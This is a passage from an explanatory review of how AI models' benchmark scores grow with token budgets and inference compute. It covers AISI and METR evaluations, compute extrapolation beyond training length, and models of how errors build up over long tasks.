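The 25% is also probably a relative increase. AISI reports a rise of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. Over the same tenfold increase, the average FrontierMath score rose 11.7 points, from about 51% to about 62.5%, which is a relative increase of 23% and close to AISI's figure. If the software figure is also relative, the two software benchmarks gained roughly 13 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

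An evaluation that stops at 1 million tokens would therefore badly underestimate these models. On SWE-Bench Pro, an evaluator could stop at 16 million and lose almost nothing. The curve on that benchmark flattened even though about a third of attempts still failed at 30 million tokens. This fits AISI's warning in March 2026 that METR's results cast doubt on whether the gains AISI saw in cybersecurity would extend to all software work.

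### Many runs stopped before the tokens ran out

Where the curves went flat, most attempts had ended before reaching the token limit. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model had repeated its answer three times. No HealthBench attempt reached the limit, so raising it would not have changed the results. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of attempts used all 10 million tokens.

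The flat curves therefore show that the models ran out of new answers under AISI's rules. Spending the same tokens differently might produce better results. McFadyen and colleagues raised the HealthBench results considerably by splitting the budget among ten separate attempts and counting only the best. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a similar result in competitive programming. A model's performance levelled off when it repeatedly checked and refined one solution, but rose further when it ran several such processes in parallel, with up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

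A model that reaches its token limit wouldn't necessarily do better with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed "Model E" hit its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But a simulated increase from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate, and the researchers concluded that the model just wrote a lot on these tasks.

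### The best answer, and the budget a model expects

AISI's curves count the best answer a model submitted, but a user who can't check the answers may have to take the last one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores most on HealthBench, where models often found a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had found it. The results on how scores grow with compute held whether the best, first or last answer was counted. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

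METR (2026), in its review of capability metrics, raises a subtler problem with measuring how well a model does with 1 million tokens. Evaluators can give it a limit of 1 million, or they can give it 10 million and see what it has achieved after the first million, as AISI did. The two methods agree only if the model works the same way regardless of how much budget it expects to have left. People do change how they work, since someone with a day for a project will plan it differently from someone with a week.

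If models behave the same way, AISI's method may make small budgets look worse than they are. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might skip the slow groundwork and submit a decent answer early. The measured gain from the next 9 million would then be too large. METR recommends telling people and agents their budget in advance, but is unsure how much difference this makes in practice.

METR also points out that evaluators often report a model's plateau score as if it were a fixed property of the model. If scores are still rising at the highest budget anyone has tried, the model has no known plateau score, and the reported number mainly reflects the budget at which the evaluators stopped.

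### Cybersecurity: late solutions and longer time horizons

Some of the strongest evidence that very large token budgets help comes from cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag challenges only after using 10 million tokens, including input, and a few of these took up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

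Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit mostly cuts off the longest tasks. These have a large effect on estimates of a model's time horizon, so even an extra 8% of tasks from a fivefold increase in budget can matter. AISI calculated the horizon at an 80% success rate for two budgets, both including input tokens. At the frontier, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

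So 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon six or seven times as long. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, then

time horizon ∝ budget^0.65

because 20^0.65 is about 7. The less capable model's figures give an exponent of 0.6. Each tenfold increase in tokens would then multiply the horizon by four or a little more. This is slower than direct proportion, but it is much better than logarithmic growth. AISI's rule of thumb points the same way. It puts the cost of work that takes a person a minute at thousands of tokens and the cost of an hour's work at millions, so work that is 60 times longer needs roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. That also gives an exponent of 0.6. The fit to individual tasks is a bit more favourable, with exponents of 0.7 to 1.0, and a week's work runs into billions of tokens.

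The 14-hour figure comes from fitting a curve to success rates on shorter tasks and extending it beyond the longest challenge in AISI's set, which takes an expert 12 hours. The sevenfold increase is therefore less certain than the finding that models solved more tasks with more tokens.

A fixed token limit can also make AI progress look slower than it is. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the frontier time horizon in these challenges had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the most recent year of its data, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

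Cost discourages evaluators from using very high token limits, because reliable curves require many runs. AISI's individual runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. But the evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* consists of five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion tokens for one model if every run uses its full budget.

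The same work examined whether shorter runs can substitute for longer ones. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run on a logarithmic scale, so success on each task goes from unlikely to likely within a fairly narrow range specific to that task. A statistical model could tell successive generations of AI models apart with as few as 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, but it could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve. The researchers conclude that evaluators will have to keep raising their budgets.

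### Machine learning research: a line that did not bend

METR's researchers built RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, when o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best models. They considered the tasks far too hard for these models. When the first graphs showed scores rising steadily with more attempts, they expected the curves to flatten soon, and could even imagine a slight flattening between 12 and 20 attempts. But scores kept rising when they collected more data, as they recount in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs...*, a post on the joelbkr blog.

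The horizontal axis of that graph counts separate attempts. The score from a single attempt usually levels off as the agent keeps working, even on a logarithmic time axis. But RE-Bench lets the agent see its score while it works, so a simple program can start one attempt after another and keep the best result. The line therefore shows what repeated attempts can achieve on tasks with a visible score, much like the coverage curves in *Large Language Monkeys*. It doesn't show that those models could make good use of one very long run.

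The joelbkr post argues that many other benchmarks also give agents too small a budget. In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. The extra time may not have caused the higher scores, since agents may keep going longer when things are going well. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate published research, the scores of the best models of April 2025 levelled off after a few hours. The post predicts that models from a year later would make better use of a larger budget, but gives no measurements to support this. It also says that METR does not know the limits of token scaling.

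*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) tests whether an agent that keeps working on the same solution does better than one that starts over many times. It covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, so the paper uses Elo ratings, which estimate how likely one competitor is to beat another. It calls the result "self-Elo" because each system in effect plays against itself at other budgets.

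On this scale, making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins 10 times out of 11. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points. The odds are the same for 100 attempts against ten, and they don't depend on how rare exceptional solutions are. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase.

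At first, the agents gained more than independent attempts did. Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens on all four benchmarks, but after a point that differed between systems and tasks, its rate of improvement began to decline and eventually fell below that of independent attempts. If the decline continues, extending a single run will gain at most a constant amount per tenfold increase in tokens, and probably less.

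The results don't show how much the later gains matter, because Elo ratings depend only on which solution is better, not on how much better it is. Running 1% faster than a rival program counts as the same win as running twice as fast. The ratings could therefore keep rising while the solutions barely improve.

### Rebuilding whole programs with up to 10 billion tokens

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has the largest budgets of any of these tests. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and look at some example tests. The new version must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model never sees. The benchmark includes 25 programs, among them interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists.

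A capability curve drawn from pass-or-fail results can show no gain even when a model completes nearly all of a task. In an example from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on one unusual case. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so these versions count as failures.

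In another case, a model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, and the run cost $2,600. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not. The benchmark is still not fully solved.

These examples show that a model can do useful work over hundreds of times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. They are weaker evidence about the slope of the curve, because larger programs need more tokens anyway. To measure the slope, we would need to compare how often models rebuild the same programs with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Memorisation may also have helped, since most of the programs are open source and the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and thinks memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, because models succeeded on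 several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did.

The original MirrorCode experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for most programs and set no time limit. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so the 19-day run would have been cut off. To use all 10 billion tokens in seven days, a model would have to process about 16,500 per second, which is possible only if the total includes the text that the model rereads at each step. Many runs will probably reach the time limit before the token limit.

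### One open problem, attempted again and again

OpenAI has measured how success on a single famous problem depends on compute. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

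After checking the proof, OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. At the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*.

A 50% success rate is enough for a problem like this, because someone only has to find the proof once and mathematicians can check it. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% after two runs and 94% after four. Outside help can also replace some of the search. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint.

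A curve for one problem avoids the mixture of easy and hard tasks that shapes most benchmark curves. But OpenAI chose this problem because its model had already solved it. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the chart doesn't show how much compute the others would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

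## What decides how much compute a given model can put to use?

How much compute a model can put to use depends largely on its training, although running the same model differently can change the limit a lot. During reinforcement learning, a model is trained on attempts up to a certain length. What it learns may or may not carry over to attempts ten or a hundred times longer.

### Working beyond the length of practice

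A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any training task might or might not keep improving when allowed 1 million. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls continued improvement beyond the training level "compute extrapolation". The idea applies to anything a model learns to use in larger amounts, such as longer reasoning or more agents. Voting among separate answers is different because an outside program does it after the answers are finished.

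Tillman defines a level N such that tasks using N operations or fewer account for 99% of all training compute. The longest training task would be a poor reference point because a model learns little from one exceptional case. For example, suppose a million training tasks use 10¹⁷ operations each and a single task uses 10²¹. The long task accounts for just under 1% of the total, so N is 10¹⁷. A few long tasks can still raise N, because the percentage is of compute, not of tasks. Ten tasks of 10²¹ operations would account for 9% of the total and raise N to 10²¹.

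Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains that the earlier trend would have produced. If f is a curve fitted to the model's scores up to N, the slope at a higher level of compute C is the number p for which

score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

A slope of 1 means the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 means no extrapolation. In the following example, N is 100,000 tokens and the score had been rising by 10 points per tenfold increase.

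| Tokens per task | Old trend continued | Actual score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (N) | 40% | 40% | – |
| 1 million | 50% | 45% | 0.5 |
| 2 million | 53% | 46.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 60% | 46.5% | 0.33 |

This model has a ceiling of 20, because it stops improving at 2 million tokens. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading models, since the companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks use.

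### Did early reasoning models stop at their training length?

Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gained nothing beyond N, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. There isn't enough public information to check the claim about o1, because OpenAI has not said how long its training attempts were, and its chart gave no compute figures. o1's best AIME score doesn't help either, because it came from choosing among many separate attempts.

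The evidence is better for open models. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limits. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought almost no gain. The models' context windows were far longer than that, so they were not the limiting factor.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Training rewards only attempts that finish within the limit, so a model learns to finish early, even on a problem that needs more work. If it does keep going, it has to work from much longer texts than it saw in training, and its reasoning often becomes wordy and repetitive.

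*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained the same small R1-derived model in two ways, both with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The ordinary version wrote one continuous text. The other worked in chunks of 8,000 tokens and had to carry whatever it needed from one chunk to the next in a short piece of text. The two did about equally well within 24,000 tokens. Beyond that, the ordinary version levelled off while the chunked one kept improving.

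So Tillman's claim holds up well for small open models of R1's generation. It is plausible for o1, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it.

### Learning to use more than the training budget

Setlur and colleagues also studied what makes extrapolation possible, using the Countdown game and long multiplication. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A small Llama model could check a proposed equation much more reliably than it could find one. After training with only 512 to 1,024 tokens, it kept solving more problems at 8 to 16 times that length. The same model was poor at checking multiplications, and 16 times more compute raised its accuracy on them by at most 2%. When the researchers first taught it to verify intermediate steps, it also improved with length on multiplication.

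The formula for repeated attempts implies that a model writing several guesses in one long answer benefits from extra guesses only if it can tell when one is right. Otherwise it can improve only by making its first guess better.

The type of training also affects how much compute a model can use. A model that learns by imitating correct solutions also learns to stop where those solutions stop. Reinforcement learning makes every step of a failed attempt less likely, including the decision to stop, so the model becomes more likely to try another check or a new approach. When Setlur and colleagues removed the learning signal from failed attempts, the number of checks levelled off and the model extrapolated less well.

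They also found that the training budget could be too small or too large. A model trained with 4,000 tokens did best at that length but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. Training with 16,000 tokens from the start was so unstable that the resulting model did worse, even at 16,000 tokens, than one trained with 8,000. They therefore began with easy problems at 8,000 tokens and moved on to harder ones at 16,000. The resulting model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, only about twice its training limit.

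Wu and colleagues got much further by changing how the model runs. In their method, a model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. The total can keep growing without any single stretch exceeding the length used in training. A model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) went from 40% to 57% on a 2025 student mathematics contest as its total grew from 16,000 to 192,000 tokens, with no extra training. After it was trained to reason from its own summaries, still in stretches of 16,000 tokens, it reached 66% with 192,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000. Extra tokens were still helping at 32 times the length used in training, although the gains were slowing, whereas with earlier training methods they had typically stopped helping at three or four times.

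To see whether the method did more than repeated sampling, Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. Given 16 attempts of 256,000 tokens each, the original model solved 20% of these problems when it worked from summaries, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Those 16 attempts use about as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers picked problems on which separate attempts had already failed.

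These results mean that where performance plateaus depends on both the model and how it is run. When the 4-billion-parameter model wrote one continuous answer, it nearly always finished within 16,000 tokens, so a higher limit would have made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar with much larger models. They capped the reasoning in each call at 16,000 tokens, the point where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, but scores still rose well beyond 64,000 tokens in total because the models could return to a question repeatedly.

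Developers can also raise N itself. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a model's reasoning grew longer during training, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average length. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems like those in training stopped improving once the training limit passed 256 tokens, but accuracy on less familiar problems kept rising with higher limits. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would therefore have stopped raising the limit much too early. The same pattern appeared when every model had 4,096 tokens at test time.

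### Looped models stop near their training depth

Some experimental models use extra compute without writing more text. A looped model sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token, so more loops use more compute. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained such models with a number of loops that varied around a chosen average, μ, then tested them with more loops. Gains levelled off near μ at all four model sizes, up to 1.3 billion parameters.

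They measured the loss, an error score for predicting text, where lower is better. With T loops at test time, it closely followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT)

where L∞ is the level at which the loss settles, and Z and z are positive numbers fitted to the data. Each extra loop removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to L∞. For a model with 140 million parameters and an average of eight training loops, the loss was 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Each loop removed more than half of what was left, so there was almost nothing to gain from a ninth. Such a curve flattens much sooner than a logarithmic one, which would gain as much between eight loops and 64 as it had between one and eight.

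Prairie and colleagues then combined this formula with one for training:

L(T) = L_train(μ, D) + Z × e^(−z × T/μ)

Here L_train is the loss that the training formula predicts from the average number of loops and the amount of training data, D. Training with more loops or more data lowers L_train, but extra loops at test time can only bring the model's loss closer to it. Because the exponent contains T/μ, a model trained with twice as many loops needs twice as many at test time to close the same share of the gap. For a model of fixed size, the best number of training loops grew roughly as the 0.4 power of training compute, so it was about 2.5 times as high with ten times the compute.

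This is the clearest measurement of a limit set by training, but it may not apply to written reasoning. The models were small, and much ordinary text may not need deeper processing to predict. Earlier researchers had found that looped models could go beyond their training depth on small artificial tasks. Rereading and checking written work also helped the models in *e3*, and a looped model has no written work to check.

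### How much training can inference replace?

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used public benchmark results to estimate how much extra inference makes up for less training. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Models with more training compute scored higher at every amount of inference compute.

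The analysis also grouped models by half-year of release. Scores levelled off in every period, but generally at a higher number of tokens in later periods, except on a test of reasoning over long documents. The rate at which scores rose with extra tokens showed no consistent trend.

These curves combine different models, which can create a plateau that no single model has. Each curve joins the average scores of the ten best models in each range of token use, and a different set of models may lead in each range. Suppose a strong model scores 50% with 10,000 tokens and 70% with 100,000, its highest setting. A weaker model scores 40% with 100,000 tokens and 60% with 1 million. Both gain 20 points from a tenfold increase, but a curve through the best score at each budget goes from 50% to 70% to 60%, which wrongly suggests that extra tokens stop helping after 100,000. Combining models can also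 make extra tokens seem more helpful than they are. If the strongest models happen to use the most tokens, gains from better training will look like gains from extra tokens.

One of Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons avoids the problem by following individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. The larger model scored higher at every budget, and both models' scores usually rose with more tokens, by amounts that depended on the task. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, each extra token added about five times as much to the larger model's score as to the smaller model's. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers. Each model had only three effort settings, too few to show much about where its scores would level off.

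The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude is also less reliable than it seems. It comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, but it counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. If the extra training compute went equally into a larger model and more data, the model would be about 3.2 times as large and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The less-trained models would then need only about 4.6 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Developers now favour smaller models and more data, so the true figure for this comparison is probably between 0.7 and 1.2.

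Ruiloba Portilla considers the result consistent with an estimate made before reasoning models existed. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied five techniques, including repeated sampling and tree search. Repeated sampling with a filter saved one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. They expected combinations of techniques to extend the trade-off to two or three orders of magnitude, but no further in most cases. The exception was tasks whose answers are easy to check, where they thought six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute might replace three of training compute.

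The two estimates are of similar size, but they measure different things. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much particular techniques could add to a given kind of model, while Ruiloba Portilla compared separate models that also differed in design, data and release date. Neither gives a general exchange rate. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, reasoning was worth four times as much training compute to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond, and some tasks probably gained almost nothing.

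A developer who plans for heavy inference can also train a smaller model on more data. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out the best model size and amount of training data when the compute budget covers both training and repeated attempts. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so halving its size allows twice as many attempts with the same compute. Using more than 100 small models, they found that the best choice was much smaller than standard formulas recommend and trained on much more data. New models built this way outperformed conventional ones with the same budgets. These models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the calculation measures coverage, so it assumes a perfect verifier.

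### Newer models mostly gain reach and reliability

Successive models can differ in reach, reliability and efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately for the 12 models in AISI's tests. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success does not count. Among the tasks within a model's reach, reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

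| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | better | better | better |
| TerminalBench | better | better | better |
| SWE-Bench Pro | better | better | better |
| FrontierMath | better | better | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | better | better | no clear change |
| HealthBench | better | no clear change | better |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag challenges. On those two and TerminalBench, both reach and reliability improved mainly on the harder tasks.

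Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and this could hide an improvement in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The distinction between reach and efficiency is less certain. If an older model needs 15 million tokens for a task and the test allows 10 million, a newer model that solves it within the limit is credited with extra reach, although the older model only needed more tokens. This may well have happened on TerminalBench, where every model was still improving at the token limit. It is less likely on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models had already levelled off.

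METR (2026) also sees some reason to believe that new models can reach certain scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached, however much was spent on running them. In a more controlled setting, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compared R1-Distill models of different sizes on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got larger, but more slowly for larger models. The larger models used no fewer tokens, however. All of these models learned from R1's worked solutions, which may be why their answers had similar lengths.

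### What one model's plateau implies for the next

Once a model's performance levels off, giving it more compute in the same way doesn't help. Its successor may still benefit from much more compute, because developers can train it on longer attempts, teach it to check its work, or run it in stretches that resemble its training. The FrontierMath results fit this pattern, but without the models' training data we can't tell how much of the newer models' advantage came from compute extrapolation and how much from training on longer attempts.

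How quickly useful budgets can grow depends partly on whether models can extrapolate beyond the length of their training attempts. Suppose a developer wants a model that makes good use of 100 million tokens per task, and plans a million training attempts on long tasks. If the model can't extrapolate, each attempt has to run to 100 million tokens, for a total of 100 trillion. If it can extrapolate to 20 times the length of its training attempts, 5 million tokens per attempt would be enough, for a total of 5 trillion. Without extrapolation, every tenfold increase in the useful budget requires training attempts ten times as long, so inference-time scaling would slow down once developers could no longer afford the training.

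A plateau that persists through several generations of models is more serious. On HealthBench, even the newest model levelled off early, despite almost a year of progress since the oldest, so something other than the training of one model must be holding scores back. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. In other fields, he expects compute extrapolation to arrive as models learn to notice small differences in quality.

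## Do errors build up over long reasoning until more of it stops helping?

Errors build up when a model can't notice and repair them, and this limits the length of task it can finish. But most of the evidence compares short tasks with long ones, which doesn't test whether more reasoning on the same task would help. In experiments that kept the task fixed and varied the amount of reasoning, more reasoning worsened performance mainly on questions that researchers wrote to cause that effect.

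### A thousand steps at 99.9%

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability q whatever happened before, and the model never repairs an error. Then

chance of finishing without an error = q^n

At q = 99.9%, a model gets through 100 steps 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

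The same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(q)

For a 50% success rate, the longest feasible task is 69 steps when accuracy per step (q) is 99%, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement adds only 0.09 percentage points to accuracy per step but makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, so progress would seem to have nearly stopped if we tracked only accuracy per step.

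Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a model catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 99.9% and nine in ten errors repaired, the remaining rate is 0.01%, and the model completes a thousand steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. If this checking doubles the tokens used per step, the model can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, using twice the compute per step. That takes much less compute than starting over after each failure, since a 10,000-step task without repairs would take about 22,000 complete attempts on average.

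Long agent runs would hardly ever succeed if every error were fatal. To have an even chance of writing a million tokens without an error, a model could make only one error per 1.4 million tokens on average. Agents' commands fail much more often than that, and the agents then try something else. So either agents repair most of their important errors, or most of their errors don't matter.

### Ord's half-life model

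Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, measuring the length of a task in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its time horizon at 50% success. T works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two shorter ones in a row.

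The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an AI to complete them more reliably. The 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh of it and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, would take about two years.

These predictions were roughly right at first. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the half-life model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that AI models' 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, consistently shorter than the half-life model predicts.

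In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The next table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

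| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k raises the success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes if k = 1 but only about 30 seconds if k = 0.6. Ord warns that such figures are very uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long.

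### Does an agent become safer the longer it has worked?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote, so the fall does not necessarily show that agents recover from mistakes or settle into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest, and its failure rate stays constant during each task. It succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that would imply a 4% success rate on ten-hour tasks. Instead, the agent succeeds at 25% of them, and nearly all of those successes are on the easier kind.

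Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If the curve for a whole set of tasks has a k below 1, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the same curve more precisely can't show which.

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. When Zhao took this into account, the evidence that failure rates fall during a task disappeared. In an older release of the data, failure rates seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they seemed to rise for three of the five strong models that allowed the strictest comparison, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on.

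This analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The small model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when the task continued. With gpt-oss-20b, extending the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 32 percentage points.

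So the same steps became harder inside a longer task. The longer lists in the prompt added only 144 tokens, but they caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. On at least some tasks, both models also failed faster in the second half of the longer runs than in the first. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks.

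The half-life model is therefore still a useful rough summary of how success falls across a set of tasks, but it can't show whether errors build up during a run. Zhao's experiment shows that errors can build up, at least in two small models doing arithmetic without tools.

### Puzzles that defeat models after 20 or 30 moves

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the architecture of language models sets a limit on exact step-by-step work. They asked 12 models to put lists of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 moves, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. On puzzles of more than 20 moves, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds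 the solution.

In their explanation, each step is riskier than the one before, because the model has to find the current state in an ever longer text. They estimate GPT-4o's error rate at step d as

error rate = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

These errors give GPT-4o an even chance of failure after about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would have reached that point after about 34 steps. For 95% reliability, the limit is two steps.

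Guo and colleagues also tried to raise the limit. Asking models to reason for longer improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and training one model on ideal solutions improved it by 0.9 points. They conclude that more reasoning or training can't remove the limit, which is a lot to infer from one 8-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 examples. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so these might have done better with more compute. Longer puzzles are also harder in two ways, because a model has to find the right moves as well as keep track of the list.

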